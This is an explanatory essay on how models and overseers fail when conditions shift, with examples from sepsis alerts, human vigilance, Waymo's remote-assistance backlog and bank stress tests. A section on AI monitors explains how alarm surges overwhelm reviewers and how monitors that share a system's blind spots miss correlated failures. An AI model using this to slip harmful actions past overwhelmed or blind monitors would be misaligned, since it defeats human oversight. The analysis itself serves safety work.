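In an older case, a hospital system failed in the other direction, by giving too many warnings. Many American hospitals used a model from the records company Epic to warn staff about patients who might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found that daily alerts rose by 43% when the first wave of COVID-19 arrived, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients,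 so the number of alerts per patient more than doubled.

Several kinds of distribution shift probably happened together. Hospitals cancelled planned operations, so the patients who remained were sicker on average. Serious infection became more common, and signs that had often pointed to bacterial sepsis could now point to COVID-19. COVID-19 can also cause sepsis, so some of the extra alerts may have been right, and a count of alerts can't show how many were false.

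Staff can't respond properly to a flood of warnings. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the University of Michigan's hospital switched off an AI model in April 2020 because of spurious alerts.

The model also had problems before the pandemic. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues tested it on pre-pandemic patients in Michigan. It missed 67% of those with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. The model is therefore a poor example of an excellent system that failed only in a crisis.

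### When the recession pattern carries over

An AI model with the same information as economists would have the same trouble forecasting a recession a year ahead. The live test of language models gives no reason to expect otherwise, and the gains from *MACROCAST* were most stable for the current month and the next. An AI model used to forecast next year's economy is therefore likely to miss most recessions, even if it is accurate on average.

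A good average is less likely to mislead when there are clear signs of the event in advance and the model has learned from enough similar cases. A heatwave three days away already affects the atmosphere, and AI models have thousands of hot days to learn from. If they also forecast a range of outcomes instead of one average, they can do well even on record heat. Construction closures also have visible signs, because a car's sensors can detect cones and patrol cars. More training on closures could plausibly fix the problem, and a software update could then bring the fix to every car.

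The greatest risk is an event that gives clear signs but is stronger than anything of its kind in the training data. The cyclone experiment suggests that an AI model would underestimate such an event, and the Dubai experiment suggests that the error might not show up in the model's global scores. Zhang and colleagues recommend running physics-based models alongside AI ones. This seems sensible even where AI models have better averages, because the laws of physics still apply in an unprecedented storm. Economists have no equally reliable fallback, since their models depend on how people behaved in the past, and people may behave differently in the next crisis.

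## Do overseers hold up when many things go wrong at once?

An AI model that underestimates an unprecedented storm does less harm if an overseer catches the error in time. An overseer is a person, team or program that checks another system's work and can correct or stop it. But overseers also build most of their track record in calm periods, when the system they watch is usually right and few cases need attention at once.

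### Rare problems are easier to miss

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. Many later studies have found this "low-prevalence effect" (prevalence is the share of cases that contain a target), even when people can look for as long as they like. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, report that lowering prevalence alone has raised miss rates from 10% to between 30% and 40%.

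The table gives results from three settings. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested radiologists on mammograms. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. The last two rows come from an airport screening game described in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science.

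| Searchers | Prevalence | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 50% | 12% |
| Radiologists | about 1% | 30% |
| Students | 10% | 51% |
| Game players | above 1% for each item | 8% |
| Game players | below 0.15% for each item | 73% |

Evans and colleagues slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six of the hospital's 14 radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory. The radiologists had missed 15 cancers in their normal work. In the laboratory, all six readers found the same seven of those, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The comparison isn't perfect, because a false alarm in a laboratory doesn't send a patient for more tests, which could make radiologists more willing to report cancer.

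When targets are rare, people seem mostly to want more evidence before they report one. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large rise in this threshold, but no consistent change in people's ability to tell targets from non-targets. The hospital results fit this pattern less well. Under a bell-curve model, if only the threshold had moved, false alarms should have fallen from 27% in the laboratory to about 10% in normal work, but they fell only to 20%. However, there were only 50 healthy cases, so that gap amounts to just five mammograms.

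Long periods of watching can also make people worse at telling signals from noise. *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement* found that this ability declined as a session went on, while people's thresholds for reporting a signal rose. In another experiment, described in FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013), people watching simulated security cameras missed about 45% of threats when only two appeared in two hours.

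Laboratory studies may overstate the size of the effect in real jobs. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when researchers told people after every image whether they were right, which rarely happens there. They also found signs that small studies with dramatic results were more likely to be published.

A high threshold for raising an alarm is often sensible while targets are rare, but at a turning point, overseers still have that threshold when the first bad cases arrive. People do adapt. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test in which airport screeners examined five sets of bags, with threats common only in the fourth. The screeners began detecting more of the threats only after meeting a run of them in the fourth set, and they stayed better in the fifth.

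The game results suggest that the rarity of each kind of problem also matters. An overseer who finds ordinary errors every day could still miss a kind that almost never occurs, although some of the game's rarest items may simply have been hard to see.

Adding more people doesn't always help. Epping and colleagues found that when 10% of the cells were cancerous, a majority vote among seven students missed even more than the average student did. If each person has a chance *p* of spotting a target, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two out of three spot it is:

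*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

When *p* is 49%, this comes to slightly more than 48%. Voting strengthens whichever answer is more common, which here was the wrong one. The students also knew what share of the cells were cancerous, so not knowing the base rate can't explain their misses.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why automating a factory or cockpit can make the work left to people harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, who usually have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

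After about half an hour, people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. They also won't monitor a system effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Automatic controls can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too big to control.

Taking over is harder still, because operators lose manual skills they don't use and need time to work out what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Operators who take over in an emergency don't have that time, and they need more skill than usual because the plant is behaving strangely. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training people. The first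 generation of overseers can hide this need because they learned their skills by doing the work themselves.

Bainbridge proposed shutting a process down automatically when doing so is simple and cheap. That would work for many AI programs that write code or reports, but less well for a car, which can create a new hazard by stopping in the middle of a junction.

Psychologists use the term "complacency" for people's tendency to check a reliable machine less. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010 and, according to the summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), explained complacency by how people divide their limited attention. A complacent overseer can miss a problem that the machine didn't flag (an error of omission) or follow its bad advice (an error of commission). *Trusting the Tool* (2026) uses this distinction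 to study AI models that rely on other software.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured errors of commission. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

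Every radiologist saw the ten good suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much that short record added to their trust. It does show that expertise reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

### People checking AI agents

Recent studies of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, have found similar lapses. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people use a coding agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a test that participants could see in two, and passed the test but had a hidden defect in two. Participants knew that the test covered only basic functions, yet they found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases.

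Participants were also confident when they were wrong, rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the failed cases. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair.

The agent's code was wrong in four of the six tasks, so this didn't test whether overseers become complacent after an agent has long performed well. But in separate interviews, one regular AI user described such complacency: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

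A clearer display may not be enough to fix this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed.

Some overseers do much better. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a trial in which general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations, or invented details, in 6.5% of an AI system's responses. Cardiologists who oversaw the system usually caught them, and the doctors and the system together made fewer errors overall. But these hallucinations were fairly common and the doctors were experts on the subject, so this was an easier test than catching a rare error in a long stretch of good work.

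The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra work. This suggests overseers may do worse in a crisis, when there are many more errors to correct.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco put out traffic lights at major junctions. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo had about 1,000 driverless taxis in the city. Its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as a human driver should, but in uncertain situations the car can request advice from a remote worker. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the worker doesn't steer the car and only sends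 a signal about the safest action.

Waymo gave its account three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday, but they sent so many requests for confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

People posted videos of Waymos stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing. Some were blocking other Waymos. Mayor Daniel Lurie heard that some were also blocking emergency vehicles, and asked Waymo's chief executive by phone to take the cars off the road. Waymo suspended the service on Saturday evening, directed its cars to pull over and returned them to depots in waves. Tow truck operators said they spent hours removing cars before the service resumed on Sunday afternoon.

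Before Waymo explained the backlog, outside experts suspected that the mobile phone network had failed and cut the cars off from remote staff. Smith considered that possibility in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, but also suggested that the cars might have rejected the advice they received or that Waymo might have managed the excess requests badly. Waymo's explanation supports the idea of an overload, but the company gave no figures for staff, requests or waiting times, so outsiders can't tell how much the phone network or poor management of the queue contributed.

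Waymo introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it first deployed its cars, and says they worked in smaller outages. Those outages tested whether a car could handle a dark traffic light with occasional help, but not whether the staff could help hundreds of cars at once.

To fix this, Waymo gave the cars more information about outages so that they can proceed more decisively. If the cars send fewer requests for help, the queue will be shorter, but staff will also check fewer of the cars' decisions during an outage. Whether that makes the cars safer depends on how often staff had been correcting them, and Waymo gave no figure for that either.

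### How a queue gets out of hand

Suppose remote staff can answer 1,200 requests an hour and usually receive 200. A power failure then raises demand for one hour, after which it returns to normal. In the table, requests arrive evenly and staff answer them in order.

| Requests in the hour | Backlog after one hour | Wait for the last in line | Time to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | none | none | – |
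| 1,300 | 100 | 5 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 1,800 | 600 | 30 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 3,000 | 1,800 | 90 minutes | 108 minutes |

Staff who can answer 1,200 requests an hour fall 600 behind during an hour in which 1,800 arrive. Once demand returns to 200 an hour, they can clear the backlog at 1,000 an hour, which takes 36 minutes.

The staff could handle any number of outages that each brought 1,100 requests an hour, 5.5 times normal demand, without a backlog. Their perfect record would not show that people wait half an hour when demand reaches nine times normal.

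A record from ordinary times can also make the staff look far larger than necessary. If 1,000 cars each requested help about once every five hours, independently of one another, the hourly total would average 200 and rarely differ from that by more than about 40. Nobody looking at those figures would expect 1,800 requests in an hour. But a power failure gives all the cars a reason to request help at the same time, so their requests are no longer independent. Bank supervisors have a similar problem when many banks weaken together.

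Smith warned that delays could spiral. Suppose each waiting car blocks others and so causes one extra request an hour. The hour with 1,800 requests from the power failure itself then ends with a backlog of about 1,030 instead of 600. When the lights come back on, the waiting cars are causing about 1,030 extra requests an hour, but staff can handle only 1,000 beyond normal demand, so the backlog keeps growing. To stop this, the company would have to deal first with the cars blocking others, or take cars off the road, as Waymo did.

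People who review AI-written research may face the same kind of overload. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. Unlike Waymo's staff, reviewers can clear their queue by approving work they haven't read properly, so their overload leads to missed errors, which are much harder to see than stopped cars.

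### AI monitors when bad cases surge

An AI monitor can check far more cases than people can, but someone has to decide how suspicious a case must be to raise an alarm. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 actions by AI agents every day, and 0.1% of the actions are harmful. Its developers choose a threshold that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Staff can review 1,500 alarms a day and stop every harmful action they review. Now suppose the share of harmful actions jumps from 0.1% to 5%.

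| | Ordinary day | Crisis day |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 100 | 5,000 |
| Harmful actions flagged | 90 | 4,500 |
| Harmless actions flagged | 999 | 950 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 8% | 83% |
| Alarms that staff review | all 1,089 | 1,500 of 5,450 |
| Harmful actions stopped | 90 (90%) | about 1,240 (25%) |

This is a label shift, so the monitor works as well as before. But staff now stop only a quarter of the harmful actions because they can't get to most of the alarms.

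The old threshold is also too high for the new conditions. If it best balanced misses against false alarms on ordinary days, and suspicion scores follow bell curves, the best threshold in the crisis would catch about 99% of harmful actions and flag 11% of harmless ones. It would raise about 15,400 alarms a day, ten times what the staff can review.

Automatically blocking every flagged action might be a better response. With the original threshold, 92% of the blocked actions would be harmless on an ordinary day, but only 17% would be in the crisis. Staff could switch to this policy if they knew that harmful actions had become more common.

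A rise in alarms doesn't prove that harmful actions have surged, because a rise in the false alarm rate from 1% to 5.4% would also produce about 5,450 alarms. The sepsis alerts of 2020 were hard to interpret for the same reason. But here, reviewing a random sample of 50 alarms would probably settle the question. About 41 would be correct if harmful actions had surged, and about one if they hadn't.

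An AI reviewer may depend on people to tell it that conditions have changed. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 to check financial figures in AI-written drafts. Its instructions said that checking a whole draft would take 27 minutes and that letting an error through would waste ten hours. A full check would therefore save time on average if the error rate was above 27/600, or 4.5%. The model checked more when the researchers told it that the error rate was higher, though not in the pattern their theory predicted.

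At a turning point, the stated error rate could be badly out of date. If the instructions said 2% but the true rate had risen to 20%, a reviewer that skipped its checks would save 27 minutes per draft but lose an average of 120 minutes.

### Monitors with the same blind spots

Littlewood and Strigini explained that separate versions of a program tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. An AI monitor could likewise fail on the same inputs as the system it watches, especially if developers built both from the same model or trained them on similar data.

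Suppose a monitor catches 90% of a system's failures in ordinary times. One failure in 20 comes from a situation that both the system and the monitor get wrong, and the monitor catches only 10% of these failures, compared with 94% of the rest. If a crisis raises the share of these failures to 80%, the monitor will catch only 27% of all failures, although neither program has changed. The monitor's earlier record was good because most failures in ordinary times were of a kind it could detect.

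Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The other seven were omissions, in which Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

The gain from 71 to 93 is a good argument for using several different monitors. But the seven misses suggest that even a varied group may share a weakness, and a situation that produced mainly omissions would expose it. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which would also increase with pooling. Real papers may also contain a different mix of errors.

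Human overseers can pass their own blind spots on to an AI monitor. Epping and colleagues point out that if people miss rare cases when they label training data, a model trained on those labels can learn to miss the same cases. The monitor would then appear accurate when tested against labels with the same mistakes.

### When overseers are alert

Overseers can also do better in a crisis, because they know that something is wrong. The airport screeners and radiologists missed fewer targets when targets were common. In the coding study, participants readily recognised faulty code when it visibly failed the test. One interviewee in the same research said that finding a made-up citation "snapped me out of it".

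Big errors are easier to catch than small ones. *EduPanel* (2026) tested experts who were checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 29% of planted errors when the rating was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four.

It is less clear that alertness lasts. When a hidden defect came straight after a visible failure, participants in the coding study dealt with it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they did so in only one of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues found the difference statistically significant, but the groups were small and the result is odd. If the effect of the failure had simply worn off, detection should have returned to about 39%, the rate for participants who hadn't yet seen a visible failure, but it dropped to 9%.

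More alert overseers may also raise more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they increased false alarms too.

Overseers can also miss more problems even as their miss rate falls, because there are more problems to miss. At the rates in the hospital study, radiologists reading 1,000 mammograms would miss three of 10 cancers when 1% showed cancer, and 60 of 500 when half did. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's remote staff almost certainly noticed that something was wrong, but that didn't shorten the queue.

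## What did bank stress tests reveal, and what did they miss?

Bank supervisors run stress tests to find out before a crisis how a bank would perform under specified severe conditions that its record may not contain. Banks had used such tests for years, but supervisors came to rely on them only after 2007, when the usual way of measuring risk failed.

### Risk measured from a calm year

Before the crisis, banks relied heavily on value at risk, which is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated probability over a set period. (Growth-at-risk applies the same idea to the economy.) *To VaR, or Not to VaR, That is the Question* (2021) describes the standard shortcut. If daily gains and losses follow a bell curve, a result at least 1.65 standard deviations below the average happens on only 5% of days. Ignoring the average daily gain, which is tiny:

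95% value at risk for one day = 1.65 × daily standard deviation × value of the portfolio

Suppose a bank holds $100 million of shares and estimates the standard deviation of their daily returns from the past 250 trading days. The actual standard deviation is 0.5% for a calm year, then jumps to 2%.

| Days in the bank's record | Estimated standard deviation | Value at risk | Chance of a larger loss the next day |
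|---|---|---|---|
| 250 calm, and the calm continues | 0.5% | $0.83 million | 5% |
| 250 calm, just as turbulence starts | 0.5% | $0.83 million | 34% |
| 240 calm, 10 turbulent | 0.63% | $1.04 million | 30% |
| 250 turbulent | 2% | $3.30 million | 5% |

A loss that should happen one day in 20 now happens one day in three, and two weeks later the estimate has barely improved. Banks can correct it faster by giving recent days more weight, but that doesn't help on the first day. A calm record can also encourage a bank to take more risk. If it caps its value at risk at $3.3 million, it can hold $400 million of shares after a calm year but only $100 million after a turbulent one.

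In August 2007, Goldman Sachs disclosed that GEO, its leading hedge fund, was down 27% for the year. David Viniar, the bank's finance chief, said it had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Khandani and Lo, in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, cite press reports that some of the most consistently profitable funds that, like GEO, traded on mathematical models lost 5% to 30% that month.

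In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated how rare the losses Viniar described would be under a bell curve. A loss of four standard deviations should happen on about one trading day in 126 years. A loss of 25 standard deviations should happen about once in 10¹³⁵ years, which is vastly longer than the age of the universe. The economist John Kay thinks Viniar meant that prices had moved far more than anything his risk managers had experienced.

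When an event happens that should be practically impossible under a model, that is strong evidence against the model. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) makes this argument about Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998 after what two of its partners called a "10 sigma" event. Suppose an investor is 99.99% sure that a bell curve is right, and the alternative is a distribution that produces a 10 sigma loss one day in 10,000. After one such loss, by Bayes' rule, the probability that the bell curve is right falls to less than one in a quadrillion.

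A jump in volatility can explain only part of the 25 standard deviations. In the example, a loss of 25 calm standard deviations is still 6.25 turbulent ones, which is almost impossible under a bell curve, so the bell curve must also have been the wrong shape. Dowd and colleagues dismiss this point, saying that heavier tails would still leave the probability absurdly small, but that depends on how heavy the tails are. Under one common heavy-tailed curve (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), a loss of 25 standard deviations should happen about once in 300 years.

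Ordinary checks could easily miss the problem. *Evaluating the RiskMetrics Methodology in Measuring Volatility and Value-at-Risk in Financial Markets* tested a widely used method on 30 large American shares from 1996 to 2000. Although the method assumed that returns follow a bell curve, it worked well for losses expected on 5% of days. But it understated the risk of rarer, larger losses, which are the most likely to get a bank into serious trouble.

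### From a scenario to a capital requirement

*Stress-testing macro stress testing* (Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, 2012) lists the four parts of any stress test: the assets and debts at risk, a scenario, a model that turns the scenario into losses, and a measure of the result. A stress test doesn't need to estimate how likely a disaster is.

The Federal Reserve tests banks with at least $100 billion in assets against a hypothetical scenario, usually a deep recession. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39%, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026).

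Models then estimate how many borrowers would default, how much the bank would lose on each loan, how the value of its trading positions would change, and how much income it would earn to offset these losses. The test tracks the bank's capital, roughly what it owns minus what it owes. Supervisors divide capital by the bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more, to get its capital ratio.

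Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets measured in this way.

| | Amount | Share of assets |
|---|---|---|
| Capital at the start | $12 billion | 12% |
| Income before losses | +$3 billion | +3% |
| Losses on loans and trading | −$6 billion | −6% |
| Lowest capital during the scenario | $9 billion | 9% |
| Minimum it must keep | $4.5 billion | 4.5% |

The bank passes, but the result also affects how much capital it must hold in ordinary times. Its ratio fell by three percentage points, so the Fed adds three points to the 4.5% minimum, plus a year of planned dividends. If the dividends come to 0.4 points, the bank needs a ratio of 7.9%. The added 3.4 points are its stress capital buffer, which can't be lower than 2.5 points. The largest banks also face a surcharge. A milder scenario therefore makes passing easier and usually lowers the capital a bank needs.

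A stress test's result depends on one hypothetical recession, so passing doesn't give the probability that a bank will survive the next one. The Fed's test also leaves out contagion, as Fed governor Michael Barr (2025) points out in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*. When several large banks are in difficulty together, each can make the others' losses worse.

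### The American test of 2009

In February 2009, when investors didn't know which banks were sound, the US Treasury announced a stress test of the 19 largest banks, each with more than $100 billion in assets. In the harsher of its two scenarios, unemployment averaged 8.9% in 2009 and 10.3% in 2010.

Supervisors published results for each bank in May. They estimated total losses of about $600 billion over two years and told ten banks to add $75 billion of capital between them. Nine did so without further government help, and the Treasury supported the tenth, the car lender GMAC. The scenario was not especially extreme. Unemployment averaged 9.3% in 2009, worse than in the scenario, and 9.6% in 2010, which was better.

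Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) report in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* that the test was widely seen as credible and was thought to have reduced uncertainty about the banks. They cite Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, who found that investors had mostly worked out which banks were short of capital but learned from the size of the shortfalls.

This is good evidence that the test informed investors, but weaker evidence that it ended the panic. Share prices had been recovering since March, two months before the results, and the Fed was supporting markets in many other ways. The Treasury had also offered capital to any bank that couldn't raise its own, which Frame and colleagues consider critical. Without that offer, news of a large shortfall could have started a run.

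### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

American supervisors had tied capital requirements to a stress test once before, for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy and guarantee home loans. From 2002 their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), required them to hold enough capital to survive ten years of severe conditions. Prominent economists concluded that the risk of insolvency for a company meeting this standard was "effectively zero".

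Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac reported far more capital than their regulator's stress test required in all 24 quarters that the test was in force, up to June 2008. The government took control of both companies that September, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

The scenario was too mild. OFHEO based it on house prices in Texas and three neighbouring states from 1984 to 1993. In the scenario, prices fell by 11% from peak to trough, compared with 18% in the real crash. They also rose for the first ten quarters, when new loans become increasingly likely to default.

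Frame and colleagues argue that a scenario isn't flawed just because reality turns out worse, since a regulator that prepared for every conceivable disaster would impose enormous costs. That is a fair defense of the 11%, but a stress scenario that begins with two and a half years of rising prices is harder to defend.

The model that predicted defaults from house prices was a separate problem. OFHEO had fitted it to loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. Even when Frame and colleagues removed any error in the scenario by using the actual path of house prices and interest rates, the model predicted too few defaults. For the end of 2007, it predicted that about 0.5% of loans would default within two years, but 2% did.

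The relationship between loans and defaults had changed, which is called concept shift. In the older data, people who borrowed more than 90% of a home's value were about four times as likely to default as those who borrowed less than 60%. By the end of 2008, they were 16 times as likely to default in recent data. Refitting the model every quarter would have cut its errors after 2006 by about half. Frame and colleagues then improved the model further by adding borrowers' credit scores, missing loan documents and local unemployment.

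| Model | House prices in the scenario | When the test would have shown too little capital |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | OFHEO's | Not before the rescue |
| Updated, with extra variables | OFHEO's | About a year before the rescue |
| Updated, with extra variables | The actual crash | End of 2006 |

The last row relies on hindsight, because nobody in 2006 knew what path the crash would take. The middle row is more useful because it shows what OFHEO might have learned from its own scenario with a better model. A year's warning would still have been late, because house prices were already falling.

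OFHEO also tested only the loans the companies already had. This avoided guessing about future lending, but loans made in 2007 and 2008 were the main cause of the companies' failure. A company could pass the test every quarter while steadily adding worse loans.

### A scenario with the wrong interest rates

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023, a day after its customers withdrew about $42 billion. It had bought long-term bonds when interest rates were low, and they lost value when the Fed raised rates. At the end of 2022, the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their value in its accounts, a gap almost as large as its total equity of about $16 billion.

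The Fed published a review of its own supervision that April. The bank had more than $200 billion in assets, but because of transition rules, the Fed wouldn't have included it in a supervisory stress test until 2024. The bank did have to run its own liquidity tests, which estimate whether a bank can pay customers who leave quickly. It repeatedly failed them in 2022, and its managers responded partly by changing the tests' assumptions.

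Including the bank in the Fed's test probably wouldn't have exposed the problem. The severe scenarios for 2022 and 2023 combined a deep recession with very low interest rates. A ten-year bond paying 1.5% loses about 20% of its value if market rates rise to 4%, but gains about 7% if they fall to 0.75%. The scenarios would therefore have made the bonds look like protection against the recession. An additional exercise in 2023 included higher rates, but it covered only trading positions at the largest banks.

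Low rates were a reasonable assumption for a recession, because the Fed had cut rates sharply in 2008 and 2020. But the scenario did not test how the banks would handle a different kind of shock.

### Why tests in good times reassure

On 19 August 2008, the IMF reported that stress tests suggested Iceland's banking system was resilient. The country's three largest banks collapsed that October. Borio and colleagues, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, say they know of no system-wide stress test before the crisis that identified the weaknesses building up.

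Alfaro and Drehmann (2009), in *Macro stress tests and crises*, examined whether better use of history would have helped. For each of 43 banking crises in 30 countries, they built a simple model of economic growth using only data from before the crisis. They then simulated a repeat of the model's worst past error and compared the resulting fall in growth with the real one.

| Crises | Number | Scenario milder than the actual fall |
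|---|---|---|
| All | 43 | 67% |
| After three years of average growth above 2% | 29 | 83% |
| After three years of average growth below 2% | 14 | 36% |
| Beginning in 2007 or 2008 | 11 | 100% |

Scenarios based on the past were therefore least adequate after good years, partly because growth has further to fall when it starts high. The sample also includes only countries that had a crisis, which raises the forecaster's dilemma. Scenarios that were too mild for these 43 cases could have been harsh enough almost everywhere else, so the 67% isn't the failure rate of stress tests in general.

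A second result is more troubling for the usual method, because only just over half of the crises followed weak or volatile growth. Most stress tests start with a recession and calculate the damage to banks, but in many real crises the banks got into trouble first and output fell afterwards.

Borio and colleagues explain why models show so little damage in good times. Lending and asset prices are high before a crisis, so profits are strong, few borrowers default and banks look well protected. Most models apply average past relationships to these healthy figures and mostly leave out the spirals in which banks sell assets, push prices down and have to sell more. Only an enormous shock will make a bank fail in such a model, and few people will take one seriously when everything is going well.

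New products are harder to stress test because they have no record from a crisis. Before 2007, banks often treated securities backed by home loans as if they were corporate bonds with the same credit rating. Borio and colleagues applied this approach to a very severe scenario, with the highest default rates ever recorded for corporate bonds, essentially those of the Great Depression. They also cut the price of the remaining bonds by three times their worst annual loss since 1990. The actual prices of the home-loan securities still fell much further than in the test for every rating except AAA, the highest.

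Borio and colleagues argue that stress tests work better once a crisis has begun, because the weak points are visible and people accept harsh assumptions. The American test of 2009 fits this view. But a crisis doesn't guarantee a good test. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed the European test in July 2011 and needed a rescue that October.

### Starting from failure

A reverse stress test starts from the assumption that a bank has failed and works back to what could have caused the failure. Borio and colleagues describe it as a way to avoid relying too much on the past. The bank in the earlier example starts with $12 billion of capital, earns $3 billion and must keep $4.5 billion, so it falls below the minimum if its losses exceed $10.5 billion. If it has $70 billion of loans and recovers half the value of each bad one, more than 30% of them would have to default. The bank's managers then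 look for events that could cause that many defaults, such as a property crash or, if most of the loans are in one town, the closure of a large employer.

This calculation would have been simple for Silicon Valley Bank. A bank with $90 billion of bonds that lose about 6% of their value for each one-point rise in interest rates would lose $5.4 billion per point, so a rise of about three points would wipe out $16 billion of equity. A supervisor seeing that figure would ask whether rates could rise that much, even if they hadn't in any recent recession, and then what customers would do when they noticed the losses.

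Reverse tests have limits too. Many combinations of events can break a bank, and someone has to decide which are plausible. Borio and colleagues warn that people usually judge this by looking at history, which brings back the problem of relying on the past. A reverse test also needs a sound model. OFHEO's model predicted only a fifth to a quarter of actual defaults in the crisis, so a reverse test based on it would have greatly overstated the fall in house prices that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could survive.

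### The Fed's new rules

In February 2026 the Fed voted to keep banks' existing stress capital buffers until 2027 while it considered public comments on its models. It still ran the annual test, and all 32 banks passed a scenario with $708 billion of losses (Daly, 2026, *US Banks Ace Fed's 2026 Stress Test*). Their combined capital fell by less than in any test since a 2020 reform (Campbell, 2026, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*).

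A smaller fall could mean that the banks are stronger or that the test is easier. In Barr (2026), *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Governor Barr dissented from both February decisions. He objected to keeping outdated buffers and said that changes to the models had made the test less severe.

On 30 September the board approved the new rules by six votes to one, with Barr again opposed. 鲍 (2026) describes them in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Each year the Fed will invite public comments on its scenarios and on major changes to its models. From 2028 it will base each bank's buffer on the average of its last two results. The Fed expects the changes to cut yearly swings in capital requirements by about half, without materially changing the overall level of the requirements.

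Averaging alone could produce that reduction. If results vary independently from year to year, the typical change in a two-year average is half the typical change in a single result. But averaging can also delay the Fed's response at a turning point. If a bank suddenly becomes riskier and its result worsens by two points, its requirement rises by only one point in the first year. The Fed is accepting that delay in exchange for more stable requirements in calm periods.

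### Should banks see the test in advance?

Banks complained that models they couldn't inspect produced large and sometimes unjustified changes in their capital requirements. Banking groups sued the Fed in 2024, and Hintze (2026) credits the lawsuit with prompting the reform. The ABA Banking Journal (2025) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, criticised the old system for limited transparency, unreasonable swings and the lack of a meaningful appeal.

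Disclosure could also improve the models. The Fed's staff memo on the proposal (2025) says the Fed would publish each model's equations, variables, coefficients, assumptions and limitations. Outside researchers could then find mistakes that Fed staff had missed, and banks could plan their lending with a better idea of the capital it would require.

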